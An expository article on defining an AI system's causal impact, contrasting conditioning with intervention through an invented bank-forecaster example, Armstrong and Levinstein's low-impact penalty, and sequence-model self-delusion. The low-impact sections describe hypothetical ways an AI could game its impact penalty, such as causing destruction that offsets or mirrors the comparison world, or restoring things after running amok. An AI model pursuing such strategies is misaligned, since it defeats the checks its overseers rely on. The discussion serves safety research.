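# Counterfactual definitions of an AI system's causal impact on future outcomes

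## Probability, causal models and a worked example

The causal impact of an AI system on a future outcome is the difference that the system's behaviour makes to that outcome. The outcome may be an event, such as a bank failure, or a quantity, such as next year's unemployment rate. It is usually written Y, or H when it is a harm specified in advance. Finding the difference means comparing what happens if the system acts with what happens if it does not. At most one of these courses of events takes place, so a definition of causal impact must specify how to describe what did not happen. There are several ways to do this, and they can give different results for the same system, even on whether it did good or harm.

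Consider an AI forecaster that monitors banks and publishes a warning when it estimates that a bank is in high danger of failing. Suppose many of the banks it warns about fail within a year. These failures alone do not show what effect the warnings had. A bank that draws a warning is usually in trouble already, and might have failed even if the forecaster had published no warning. The warning may instead have caused the failure by frightening depositors into withdrawing their money. Or the warnings may have prevented some failures by pushing owners to raise capital. A record of warnings and failures is consistent with all three possibilities. Adding the banks that drew no warning does not show which is correct, because the forecaster issued no warning about them precisely because they looked sound, and sound banks fail less often anyway.

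### Conditioning

Conditioning is the ordinary way of bringing a piece of information into a probability. Let A=1 mean that the AI acted and A=0 that it did not. The probability of the outcome given that the AI acted is the probability that both occur, divided by the probability that the AI acted:

P(Y=1 | A=1) = P(Y=1, A=1) / P(A=1)

The conditional comparison is between this number and P(Y=1 | A=0), the probability of the outcome given that the AI did not act. Anyone with a long enough record of actions and outcomes can estimate both by counting.

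Conditioning on an observation updates the observer's probabilities without changing the system observed. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which someone rolls two dice and reveals only their sum and their difference. Before any report, the probability that the difference is zero is 1/6. If the sum is two, both dice must show a one, so the probability of a zero difference rises to 1, although the dice have not changed.

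The same distinction matters for an AI that makes predictions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that estimates probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. The paper distinguishes conditioning on data, which updates the system's beliefs without changing the world, from releasing a prediction, which is an action that can change later events. A public warning about a bank tells people something about the bank's condition, and their response may alter its prospects. The conditional comparison does not separate these two effects.

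### Structural causal models and interventions

To pull them apart one needs a description of what causes what. A structural causal model is a set of equations that fixes each variable from its direct causes and independent noise. In the formal definition that Bareinboim and colleagues use, the model has four components:

- background variables U, whose values come from outside the model;
- the variables V that the model explains;
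- one function for each variable in V, of the form v ← f(direct causes of v, noise);
- a probability distribution over U.

The arrow in v ← f(…) means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, so the equation cannot be rearranged as in algebra. Given values for the background variables U, the equations determine all the other variables V, so a distribution over U yields a distribution over V. A graph can show this structure, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Bareinboim and colleagues allow several variables to share a background cause. Bengio and colleagues instead give each variable its own independent noise, so a modeller must write any common cause into the model explicitly.

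An intervention, written do(A=a), replaces the equation for A with the constant a and leaves all the other equations unchanged. In the graph, this removes every arrow that points into A (Stella, 2021, *Causal Networks*, university lectures). The idea is older than the notation, and Bareinboim and colleagues trace it to econometricians of the 1940s and 1950s, who represented a policy by altering one equation in a system.

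In the dice game, suppose the person announcing the results always reports a sum of two, whatever the dice show. This is the intervention do(sum=2). The difference is still calculated from the two real dice, so the probability that it is zero remains 1/6. That probability was 1 when we observed a sum of two, and the two probabilities are unequal only because the sum is now imposed rather than observed.

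Applied to an AI system, the operation gives the interventional impact:

P(Y=1 | do(A=1)) − P(Y=1 | do(A=0))

A randomised experiment estimates the effect of A directly. The experimenter replaces the usual causes of A with a coin toss unconnected to anything else in the system, and compares the outcomes in the two groups.

Keeping all the other equations as they were assumes that depositors would respond to an imposed warning just as they respond to one that the forecaster arrived at in its usual way. If they knew that someone was issuing warnings by coin toss, they would probably ignore them, and the experiment would then have changed the equation for bank failures as well as the equation for warnings. When a system influences outcomes through people's trust in it, this assumption needs a separate defence in each case.

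### Confounders

Confounders are the most common reason that conditioning on a variable and intervening on it give different results. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, defines confounders as variables that causally affect both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. For an AI system, a confounder is a common cause of its behaviour and the outcome, which makes the two correlate even where neither affects the other.

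The correlation can be strong enough to reverse the apparent effect. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a medical model in which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. In this model only resistant patients develop hypertension, and doctors usually prescribe a certain drug when they see it. Resistance is therefore a cause of both taking the drug, by way of hypertension, and survival. Among patients who take the drug 74 per cent survive, against 32 per cent of those who do not, so a reader of the hospital's records would conclude that the drug works.

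If a health official gives the drug to everyone, survival falls to 25 per cent, whereas withholding it from everyone gives 40 per cent. In the equations, every resistant patient who takes the drug survives and every other patient who takes it dies, so survival among the drug's users equals the share of them who are resistant. Under the doctors' habits that share is about 74 per cent, so the records were accurate but mainly reflected whom the doctors chose to treat. When everyone takes the drug, the share drops to the population's 25 per cent.

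Like these doctors, a forecaster acts on signs of a condition that has consequences of its own. It could avoid the resulting confounding only if its warnings had no connection with the causes or symptoms of failure, which would make them useless.

### Three kinds of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about cause and effect into three layers. Bareinboim and colleagues call this classification the Pearl Causal Hierarchy.

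*Seeing*, or association, concerns probabilities of the form P(Y | A). We use it to ask, for example, how learning that the forecaster warned changes the probability that the bank fails.

*Doing*, or intervention, concerns P(Y | do(A)). How likely would failure be if someone made the forecaster warn, whatever the evidence?

*Imagining* concerns what would have happened in one case, given what did happen in it. For example, this bank received a warning and failed. Would it have survived without the warning? Strictly, "counterfactual" refers only to this layer, but many writers use it for any comparison with a world that did not occur, so "case-level counterfactual" is the unambiguous term.

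Interventions are easy to confuse with counterfactuals. Stella uses the example of a driver who takes the surface streets, sits in traffic for an hour and wishes he had taken the freeway. An intervention on the route gives the expected driving time on the freeway, but the driver wants to know how long the freeway would have taken that same day, given the hour he spent on the streets. That hour is evidence about the traffic, perhaps of a brush fire nearby, and the do-operator cannot combine the actual time on one road with the hypothetical time on the other. A counterfactual calculation can, because it infers the background conditions from the case before changing the action. Timing is a rough guide to which kind of reasoning applies. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of attempts to limit what an AI changes, associates counterfactual reasoning with past events and causal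 reasoning with future events.

Data from a lower layer are generally not enough to answer questions at a higher one. Bareinboim and colleagues prove this for almost all structural causal models, meaning that the exceptions have measure zero. A longer log of warnings and failures is therefore not enough by itself to determine the interventional impact, and even a perfect experiment will usually not answer the case-level question. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, point out that conclusions about interventions generally require assumptions beyond those needed for purely associational analysis. These assumptions need not amount to a complete model. A correct graph and observational data are sometimes enough to work out the effect of an intervention that nobody has carried out.

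### The bank example

The bank, the forecaster and the numbers in the following example are invented. The numbers are simple enough that readers can check every calculation by hand.

There are three variables, each taking the value 0 or 1. E=1 means that there is evidence that a bank is weak, such as heavy losses on its loans. A=1 means that the AI publishes a warning about the bank. Y=1 means that the bank fails. One bank in five shows evidence of weakness, so P(E=1) = 0.2. The AI's warnings follow the evidence closely but not perfectly: P(A=1 | E=1) = 0.9 and P(A=1 | E=0) = 0.1. The probability of failure depends on the evidence and on the warning:

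| P(Y=1) | No warning (A=0) | Warning (A=1) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of weakness (E=1) | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| No such evidence (E=0) | 0.05 | 0.04 |

In each row the warning makes failure somewhat less likely. One may suppose that owners and supervisors take precautions when they read it.

The graph has three arrows. The arrow from E to A is there because the AI bases its warnings on the evidence. The arrow from E to Y is there because loan losses cause banks to fail whether or not anyone warns about them. The arrow from A to Y represents any effect of the warning itself. E is a confounder because it is shared background evidence, meaning facts that shape the AI's output and also cause or indicate the outcome. Any competent forecaster will have this kind of confounder.

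The structural causal model for this example has three equations. Let U₁, U₂ and U₃ be independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and let p(E, A) be the table entry for the values of E and A.

- E ← 1 if U₁ < 0.2, otherwise 0
- A ← 1 if U₂ < 0.9 when E=1, or if U₂ < 0.1 when E=0; otherwise 0
- Y ← 1 if U₃ < p(E, A), otherwise 0

An intervention on the warning replaces only the middle equation, which becomes A ← 1 under do(A=1) and A ← 0 under do(A=0). This removes the arrow from E to A, along with the figures 0.9 and 0.1. The equation for E is unchanged, so one bank in five is still weak. Conditioning on A=1, by contrast, keeps all three equations and selects the cases in which a warning appeared, and weak banks make up far more than a fifth of those. This is why the conditional comparison and the interventional impact have opposite signs in this example.

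Other equations with the same three arrows would reproduce the same probabilities. The choice among them does not affect answers to questions about observations or interventions, but it can affect answers about a particular bank, because the way U₃ enters the last equation determines which banks would have had a different outcome under a different warning.

### What depends on the definition

If a forecaster warns about a bank that then fails, its developer may be held responsible for the failure. Fokoué lists legal attribution among the questions of the imagining layer. If that is right, showing that the warnings reduce failures on average would not clear the developer, because this warning could still have caused this bank to fail. Nor would evidence that the warnings increase failures on average prove that this one did.

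A safeguard must estimate an AI system's impact before the outcome occurs. Bengio and colleagues describe a guardrail that compares two interventions, releasing a prediction and withholding it, and estimates the log-odds of a specified harm under each (the log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1−p)). The guardrail withholds the prediction if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a set threshold, so it counts only the risk that the release adds. A filter based on the association between warnings and failures would tend to block well-founded warnings, because failures are more common after those warnings than after false alarms.

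Designers can also build the definition into an AI's goal. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) considers a system that maximises U = u − μR, where u scores its assigned task, R measures its impact on the world and μ sets the weight given to impact. The system has a reason to reduce whatever R measures. If R measures association, the bank forecaster can lower its penalty by making its warnings less informative, without helping any bank. Armstrong and Levinstein do define impact by conditional probability, but they explain in a footnote that they chose it for simplicity and that someone interested in the AI's causal consequences might want a different kind of supposition.

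## Comparing the world with the AI on and the world with it off

Armstrong and Levinstein consider an AI with a harmless-sounding task, such as making paperclips or filtering the spam from one email account. A weak system would do this in the expected way. A very powerful one might turn the Earth's resources into paperclips, or shut down the internet to stop the spam. The usual remedy is to add a list of prohibitions to the goal, but the list has to grow as the system becomes more capable. Armstrong and Levinstein propose instead to penalise large changes of any kind, which requires a definition of how much the AI has changed the world.

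### The task and the penalty

In their formula, U = u − μR, the task score u has an upper bound, and the designers choose a task that lets the AI get close to that bound fairly easily. An earlier post by Armstrong, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, gives the example of an AI that values only the first thousand paperclips. Suppose that u runs from 0 to 1 and that doing nothing incurs no penalty. Any plan with μR above 1 then scores below zero, which is worse than doing nothing, however many paperclips it yields. If u had no bound, a productive enough plan could outweigh any penalty.

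The weight μ is harder to choose. Designers could begin with a μ so large that the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI starts to work. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a small reduction might take the AI from inactivity to dangerous behaviour. There may even be no safe value. People who learn that the AI has done something will discuss it and perhaps change policy. If the AI can foresee this, every useful action carries a large penalty.

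### The noisy switch

The penalty R compares the world containing the AI with a world in which nobody ever succeeded in turning it on. Armstrong and Levinstein write X for the event that the AI comes on and ¬X for the event that it does not. They make X depend on a physical accident by sending the signal that starts the AI along a wire through a noisy environment, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal.

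¬X must have a probability above zero, because conditioning on ¬X means dividing by P(¬X). This is a simple case of positivity, the condition that each compared action has some chance of occurring in every evidential situation. Any probability above zero is enough, because the division cancels its size. If one signal in a million fails, and a bank collapses in half of those cases, the probability of collapse given ¬X is 0.5, just as it would be if one signal in ten failed. The designers can therefore keep P(X) close to 1 and almost certainly get to use the machine they built.

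The AI must also base its calculations on information from before the switch, because once it is running it has conclusive evidence that X occurred, which gives ¬X probability zero. *Reduced impact AI*, an earlier sketch of the method, therefore requires the AI to consider hypotheticals in which it does not exist.

Armstrong and Levinstein would also put the AI in a sealed room, to keep onlookers from knowing whether it is on rather than to confine it. If people could see that the AI was running, their reactions would make the two worlds differ whatever the AI decided to do.

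### Why only predictable differences count

A literal comparison of the two worlds fails as a measure of impact. X and ¬X put some particles in different places, and these differences spread. Because weather is chaotic, the two worlds will eventually have different storms. By this measure, every action, including doing nothing, would have an enormous impact.

Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast on the day of a very close election. A capricious voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, and partly for that reason votes for Alice instead of Bob, which wins Alice the election. A case-level counterfactual would attribute her victory to the AI, since she would have lost without it. Armstrong and Levinstein nevertheless hold that the breakfast should not count as high impact, because all sorts of minor events could have swung an election this close. Comparing probabilities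 estimated in advance gives the result they want. If the AI cannot tell how apricots will affect the voter, it assigns the same probability to Alice winning, say 0.5, whether it is turned on (X) or not (¬X).

For this to work, the AI must estimate each probability before subtracting. *The mathematics of reduced impact* illustrates why with a hurricane. Suppose the AI predicts with certainty that switching it on will change where next year's hurricane strikes, but cannot predict where it would strike in either case. If there are a hundred equally likely places, each has a probability of 0.01 given either X or ¬X, so every difference is zero. If the AI instead estimated the distance between the two actual futures, its estimate would be large, because it predicts with certainty that the hurricane strikes a different place in each.

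*Low impact*, an online reference article on the idea, objects that counting only foreseeable effects confuses the limits of someone's knowledge with facts about the world. Such a measure might seem to let an AI release poison as long as it does not know who will be hurt. But an AI that cannot predict the victims can still predict that total deaths will rise, and a measure that includes the total will count that increase. It will still miss any effect that changes no predictable quantity.

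Measured impact also depends on how well the AI forecasts. In the discussion of *The mathematics of reduced impact*, one commenter imagines an AI that foresees that its one-word answer will make a reader sneeze, and that the sneeze will prevent a hurricane from destroying Florida. Such an AI could lower its measured impact by destroying Florida itself. Another commenter replies that a hurricane has very many random causes, so changing one of them hardly alters its probability. That seems right for sneezes, but it is less reassuring when the AI's answer proves a theorem and so leads, by steps the AI can predict, to a new source of energy.

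### Measuring the gap

Exact descriptions of worlds are no use for the comparison. Each one either includes the running AI or does not, so it has probability zero under one of the two conditions. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe a world w by a long list of values, V_w, and treat worlds with the same list as equivalent. The list might contain the air pressure in Dhaka, the average brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Their first measure is

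R = max_w |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

The AI estimates the probability of every combination of values for a list of variables, once with itself on and once with itself off, and R is the largest difference between the two probabilities. The proposed list has millions or billions of variables, as diverse as possible, in the hope that no system could gain great power without disturbing some of them. The AI's own electricity consumption can't be on the list because it reveals X directly, but a whole county's consumption can. The variables only define what the AI estimates, so nobody needs to measure them.

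Taking the maximum detects an AI that makes one particular combination of values likely, but it can miss a large change spread over many combinations. This problem grows with the number of variables. Suppose the variables are thirty coins, and the first always shows heads if the AI is on and tails if it is off, while the other twenty-nine remain random. Each possible combination then has a probability of 1 in 2²⁹ under one condition and zero under the other. R is therefore about two in a billion, even though looking at the first coin would show whether the AI was on. Adding up the differences, as *The mathematics of reduced impact* does, gives 2, the highest possible total.

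The choice of variables also affects the measured impact. Naiff and Goel relay an argument about an AI that calculates that its actions will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact were measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be trivial in comparison. The variables must therefore reflect what people care about, which makes it less likely that impact can be defined without first defining human values.

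A second measure concerns how much it matters to know X. Let 𝒰 be a large set of utility functions, each of which scores worlds by some standard, and let ℱ be a large set of facts compatible with both X and ¬X. Then

R = max |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|, over all u′ in 𝒰 and all S ⊂ ℱ

Here E is an expected value and S is whatever facts someone already knows. If u′ counts solvent banks, for example, the expression is the difference between the expected number with the AI on and the expected number with it off. Armstrong and Levinstein want 𝒰 to represent more or less everything humans may care about, and they exclude functions that assign value to X itself. The functions need a common scale, because multiplying one of them by a thousand multiplies its difference by a thousand. ℱ also has to be chosen carefully. If it includes the fact that the election is tied except for one voter, who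 will choose Alice if and only if he eats apricots, then X determines the result given those facts, and the breakfast again counts as high impact.

The third measure treats impact as detectability. If no record remains of someone who lived in nineteenth-century London, and all of today's evidence leaves us unable to tell whether they existed, they probably had very little impact. Armstrong and Levinstein apply this to a slice of the future, perhaps fifty years after the switch. An ideal reasoner examines the slice for signs that the AI was ever on. With all the data such a reasoner might always succeed, so they measure how much data it would need. Let g^ρ be a random sample containing a proportion ρ of the data, and b the background information from before the switch:

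R = the smallest ρ for which E′[P(g^ρ | X, b) / P(g^ρ | ¬X, b)] > 10, or for which the inverted ratio passes the same test

E′ is the AI's limited estimate of what the ideal reasoner would find. The paper calls the threshold of 10 somewhat arbitrary. For someone who began with even odds, data ten times as likely under X as under not-X would raise the probability of X to 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

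An AI that changes the world drastically leaves traces everywhere, so a small sample is enough to detect its impact. R as printed is therefore small when the impact is large, and subtracting μR would reward the AI for leaving fewer samples free of traces. Replacing ρ with 1 − ρ would make R increase with impact.

A reader of *Reduced impact AI* objected that the AI could run amok for 49 years and spend the fiftieth restoring everything. Another reader replied that the AI would then have to recreate the missing art and people and somehow replace the light that had already left the solar system. Comparing the two worlds over a long period instead of at a single moment would make the deception even harder.

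### When conditioning and intervening agree

All three measures use ordinary conditional probabilities. The footnote by Armstrong and Levinstein would allow interventions instead, but this makes no difference when the switch is truly random.

The bank forecaster illustrates this when it is connected to such a switch, so that it issues no warnings when X fails. The noise in the gas is independent of the three random numbers in the earlier equations. Conditioning on X selects cases only by this noise, so one bank in five is weak whether the AI is on or off. Intervening on X also leaves that proportion unchanged. With the forecaster off, the failure rate is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 16 per cent. With it on, the failure rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.51 for weak banks and 0.1 × 0.04 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.049 for the others, or 14.12 per cent overall. Switching the system on therefore lowers the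 failure rate by 1.88 percentage points on either definition. This is the effect of the forecaster's whole policy, the rule that maps every input to an action. The effect of any single warning still depends on the evidence about the bank.

Organisations rarely decide at random whether to turn on their AI. Suppose instead that a regulator deploys the forecaster when it sees signs of a banking crisis. Those signs are a confounder, so conditioning and intervening again give different results, and P(Y=1 | X) will be high even if every warning helps. The conditional definition would penalise the AI for a crisis it was deployed only to monitor.

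### What a blocked signal reveals

Even a physical noise source may not be random in the required sense. A critic of the proposal points out that, on some interpretations of quantum mechanics, hidden variables determine events that look random, and those variables might affect other things. No one knows exactly how the signal and the gas interact either, so whether the signal works is evidence about the laws of physics.

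This second effect can be surprisingly large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two theories are equally probable, and that the signal fails once in a thousand times under the first and once in ten under the second. If the signal succeeds, their probabilities change only to about 53 and 47 per cent, but if it fails, the probability of the second theory rises to 99 per cent. Physics is then probably different in the comparison world, and R mixes that difference with the effects of the AI.

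Hidden variables and unknown physics are both confounders here, so intervening on the switch removes the confounding. Under do(X=0), each theory keeps its 50 per cent probability. Writing the accepted physics into the definition of X is a worse fix. The critic imagines a technology that is harmless under the accepted theory but would destroy the world under the true one. An AI that assumed the accepted theory would calculate that building this technology has no impact.

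*Which counterfactuals should an AI follow* uses the example of a juror to show another way interventions can mislead. A journalist blurts out that the defendant took part in a brawl, and the judge tells the jury to reason as if he had not. If the juror sets the brawl to "false" by intervention but still remembers what the journalist and the judge said, the juror has to explain those remarks some other way, perhaps by a conspiracy to frame the defendant. That would be a reason to acquit, which the judge did not intend. The AI avoids this problem if it reasons only from information available before the switch.

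People draw conclusions from a blocked signal too. *Humans get different counterfactuals*, a post that Armstrong and Levinstein cite, suggests that people might decide such an improbable event proves all their models wrong and behave wildly, or they might feel embarrassed and turn the AI on anyway. If they turn it on, the comparison fails, because the world given ¬X also contains the AI. Anything the AI does, however destructive, then happens in both worlds, so R is close to zero.

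The post's solution is to add an ordinary gate before the X gate. The first gate passes the signal 99 per cent of the time and the X gate passes it with probability 1 − ε, where ε is tiny. People cannot tell which gate blocked a signal, though the AI still calculates with ¬X. The X gate accounts for 0.99ε / (0.01 + 0.99ε) of all blocked signals, or roughly 99ε. If ε is one in a million, that is about one in ten thousand, so people will assume that the ordinary gate failed. A one-in-a-hundred failure gives them no reason to doubt their models, which prevents the panic. They would still retry immediately unless they had committed in advance not to, which they can do because the failure is likely enough to plan for.

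Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest making the AI disregard later attempts to switch it on. They propose adapting a method from *Acausal trade barriers*, a post about stopping AIs from cooperating with others they have no causal connection to, but do not work out the details.

If people do not restart the same AI after a failure, they could start a different AI with the same kind of penalty or rely on another safety method. The critic objects to both. If every AI with this kind of penalty would destroy the world when switched on, each would be compared with a destroyed world, so destroying the world would count as low impact. The critic argues that if people rely on another safety method and it works, they did not need the low-impact AI, and if it fails, the low-impact AI will try to make its own world resemble a ruined one. The claim about success is hasty, since a low-impact AI might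 still be cheaper or available sooner, but the claim about failure is harder to answer.

Delaying the successor does not remove the problem either. If the successor starts after three months, each AI could prepare a device that explodes at the four-month mark, so the explosion would occur in both worlds. One reply in the discussion of *Reduced impact AI* is that a second AI causes no difficulty if it is independent of the first. But a successor that people start because the first AI failed is not independent of it.

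### Letting the answer through

A useful AI has to change something. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for this by adding its output, O, to both conditions:

R = max_w |P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | ¬X, O)|

If the AI is off, a random source supplies the message, so that O has some probability under ¬X. R then penalizes any influence the AI has on the world except through the content of its message. For the bank forecaster, this exempts almost every effect that matters. A warning that starts a run on a bank adds nothing to R, because the comparison world contains the same warning and presumably the same run. They acknowledge that the message can still be very dangerous.

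Conditioning on the message also brings back the problem of strange explanations. A random source produces any given message of 1,000 bits with a probability of about one in 10³⁰¹. Given ¬X and a coherent message of that length, almost any other explanation is more probable. For example, a cosmic ray might have turned the AI on by another route, in which case the comparison world would contain the AI. *Reduced impact AI* therefore specifies that the random source produced the message in the comparison world.

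Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest avoiding this problem by conditioning on a success that could plausibly happen without the AI. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and if it is off, a stock is chosen at random instead. A year later someone announces whether the chosen stock outperformed all the others. A random choice would do so one time in a thousand, so no cosmic ray is needed to explain an announcement of success. Given that announcement, the world with the AI on has to resemble one in which the random choice was lucky.

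## How shared evidence distorts the comparison, and what removes the distortion

With the noisy switch, conditioning and intervening give the same result because chance alone decides whether the AI runs. The bank forecaster's warnings depend on the evidence instead, which is enough to make a helpful warning look dangerous.

### The bank example in full

Imagine 10,000 banks, 2,000 of them weak, that behave exactly as the probabilities in the example predict:

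| Banks | Warned | Warned and failed | Not warned | Not warned and failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of weakness | 1,800 | 900 | 200 | 120 |
| No such evidence | 800 | 32 | 7,200 | 360 |
| All | 2,600 | 932 | 7,400 | 480 |

The conditional comparison uses only the bottom row:

P(Y=1 | A=1) = 932 / 2,600 = 0.358

P(Y=1 | A=0) = 480 / 7,400 = 0.065

Warned banks fail about 29 percentage points more often than unwarned banks, and someone who mistook this difference for the effect of the warnings would want to shut the forecaster down.

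An intervention treats all the banks alike. If someone makes the forecaster warn about every bank, half of the 2,000 weak banks fail, and so do 4 per cent of the other 8,000, which makes 1,320 failures. If someone silences it, 60 per cent of the weak banks and 5 per cent of the others fail, which makes 1,600. As probabilities:

P(Y=1 | do(A=1)) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.132

P(Y=1 | do(A=0)) = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.160

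The interventional impact is −0.028, so a warning removes 2.8 points of risk on average.

The sign flips in the conditional comparison because weak banks make up 69 per cent of the warned group and under 3 per cent of the unwarned group. If the warnings had no effect, so that every bank kept its no-warning failure rate, the warned group would still fail at a rate of 0.692 × 0.6 + 0.308 × 0.05 = 0.431, which is 36.6 percentage points above the unwarned group. The real warnings lower the warned group's rate by 7.2 points, which leaves the observed gap of 29.4 points.

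That 7.2-point benefit is larger than the average of 2.8 because the forecaster mostly warns weak banks, which gain most from a warning. Since 26 per cent of banks receive a warning, the benefit to the whole population is 0.26 × 7.2, or 1.88 points. This matches the on-off comparison for the forecaster's policy.

The conditional comparison becomes less accurate as the forecaster improves. If the forecaster warned about 99 per cent of weak banks and 1 per cent of the others, warned banks would fail 48 per cent of the time and unwarned banks 5 per cent, a gap of 43 points, even though each warning would have the same effect as before. If the forecaster ignored the evidence and tossed a coin to decide which banks to warn about, the conditional comparison would give the correct −2.8 points.

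### Evidence about how the world works

So far the warning has carried information about the state of the world, namely whether this bank is weak. An AI's output can also carry information about how the world works. An evaluator may not know whether warnings mainly frighten depositors or mainly prompt owners to raise capital. Each possibility is a different causal model, W, and the evaluator gives each one a probability P(W) based on the available data. The probability of failure after someone sets the output to a is

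Σ_W P(W) P(Y | do(a), W)

whereas the probability of failure after someone observes the output a is

Σ_W P(W | a) P(Y | a, W)

The expressions differ in two places. Replacing P(Y | do(a), W) with P(Y | a, W) introduces confounding by the state of the world, as in the bank example. Replacing P(W) with P(W | a) introduces confounding by mechanism, because the evaluator now treats the output as evidence about which model is true.

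A second invented example isolates the mechanism. Two models are equally probable, and neither contains a confounder of its own. The AI has learned from old banking data which one is true, and it warns mostly when warnings help.

| Model | Failure without warning | Failure with warning | How often the AI warns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depositors panic | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.1 |
| Owners raise capital | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.9 |

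For an evaluator who does not know which model is true, making the AI warn gives a failure probability of 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.175, which is 7.5 percentage points higher than the 0.10 without a warning. Observing a warning, however, raises the probability of the capital-raising model from 0.5 to 0.9, so the conditional probability of failure is 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.075. Warnings therefore seem to reduce the risk by 2.5 points. In this example, confounding by mechanism makes a harmful warning look beneficial, whereas confounding by state in the earlier example created the appearance of a danger that did not exist.

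An evaluator who sees the AI choose to warn is right to learn from that choice, because the AI has more information about depositors than the evaluator does. But the evaluator should not draw the same lesson when a person, a rule or a random draw imposed the warning, because an imposed warning is not evidence about what happened before it. Bengio and colleagues build this into their predictor by requiring that an intervention on a released prediction leave beliefs about past variables unchanged, and by counting the causal models among those variables. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, makes a similar point that a question-answering system should treat its report as an intervention if it models the report as a result of its own parameters.

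The two kinds of confounding also require different data. Loan losses vary between banks, so an evaluator can compare banks with similar losses. But the same causal model applies to every bank, so the records contain no banks under a different model for comparison. An experiment that assigns warnings at random balances the losses across groups. It also shows how depositors and owners respond, which helps to identify the true model.

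### Models that read their own outputs as evidence

An AI can make this mistake about itself. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) studies the mistake in sequence models, such as language models, which predict the next item in a series from the items so far. Someone can turn such a model into an agent by training it on records of an expert at work and then letting it take whatever action it predicts the expert would take next. Each action becomes part of the history the model uses to make its next prediction.

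The smallest example has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. Each box is equally likely to hold the prize. The training data come from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. Someone watching the expert can always locate the prize by conditioning on which box the expert opens. If the expert opens box 1, the prize is in box 1.

Now the model has to choose without information about where the prize is. It predicts that the expert would open each box with probability 1/2, so it picks one at random, say box 1. Then it conditions on that action. In its training data, the expert opened box 1 only when the prize was there, so the model now predicts with certainty that the prize is in box 1 and that it will win. It would have made the same prediction about box 2 if it had picked that one. Its real chance of winning is 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this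 error a self-delusion.

Bayes' rule shows where the error enters. Let θ be the position of the prize and a the box opened. For an observed action,

P(θ | a) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ)

The factor P(a | θ) measures how strongly the expert's choice points to the prize. The model made its own choice without knowing θ, so that factor has no place in the calculation. Treating the action as an intervention drops it:

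P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) = 1/2

The model can still learn from what it finds in the box, because that does depend on θ. But it needs the right causal graph to do this calculation. If opening a box determined where the prize was, the certainty would be justified.

The delusion can sustain itself over repeated choices. Ortega and colleagues simulate a gambling machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert in the model pulls the best arm 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. In one run of 20 rounds, a model that conditioned on its own actions pulled arm 3 nineteen times, although arm 1 was the best and the run produced only five payouts.

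This persistence arises because each pull of arm 3 without a payout doubles the model's odds that arm 3 is the best, against any one other arm. The missing payout should divide those odds by three, since 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. But the model also treats the pull itself as evidence of what the expert knows, which multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of this model, and in two of them it settled mostly on a wrong arm. In the three runs where the model treated its actions as interventions, it tried more arms early and was mostly pulling arm 1 by the end. Six runs are only an illustration, but the calculation above holds for every pull.

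A language model's actions are the words it writes. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer corrects it twice, saying the menu has tacos, and both times it agrees but returns to cheeseburgers when asked again. Its false sentence is still in the text it conditions on, where it counts as evidence just as much as a sentence from someone who had read the menu. The same thing could happen on a larger scale if a model's writing enters a web archive and later training treats it as human testimony.

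The effect is small when the rest of the text already contains what the model would otherwise infer from its own words. For example, a forecaster that has read a bank's accounts learns nothing more about the bank from its own warning. But if it hasn't read them and is asked how likely the bank is to fail if the forecaster issues a warning, it will condition on the warning and answer 0.358, when the correct answer for an imposed warning is 0.132.

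Training can remove the delusion if the expert is available. The model predicts the expert's action and then takes an action of its own. The expert, who knows θ, reveals what they would have done, and the training penalises the model for giving that action a low probability. Ortega and colleagues call this counterfactual teaching. Recordings of the expert are generally not enough. Once the model acts differently from the recorded expert, the rest of the recording no longer applies, and another recording that begins with the model's action may come from a case where the prize was elsewhere. Ortega and colleagues describe learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

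### Adjusting for the evidence

When θ is known, conditioning on an action and intervening on it give the same prediction. The same is true of E in the bank example. Among weak banks, a warning changes the failure rate from 0.6 to 0.5 whether the forecaster chose to warn or someone made it warn. An evaluator who can see E can therefore compare warned and unwarned banks within each row and then average the rows. This is the back-door adjustment formula:

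P(Y=1 | do(A=a)) = Σ_e P(E=e) P(Y=1 | A=a, E=e)

Ordinary conditioning uses the same failure rates but weights them by P(E=e | A=a), the mix of banks among those that received output a. The adjustment weights them by P(E=e), the mix in the whole population, which gives 0.132 and 0.160.

Backdoor paths are paths in the graph that start with an arrow pointing into A, such as A ← E → Y. The variables in the adjustment must block every such path and must not include consequences of A. If warnings cause failures by making depositors withdraw their money, comparing only banks with equal withdrawals would hide this harm.

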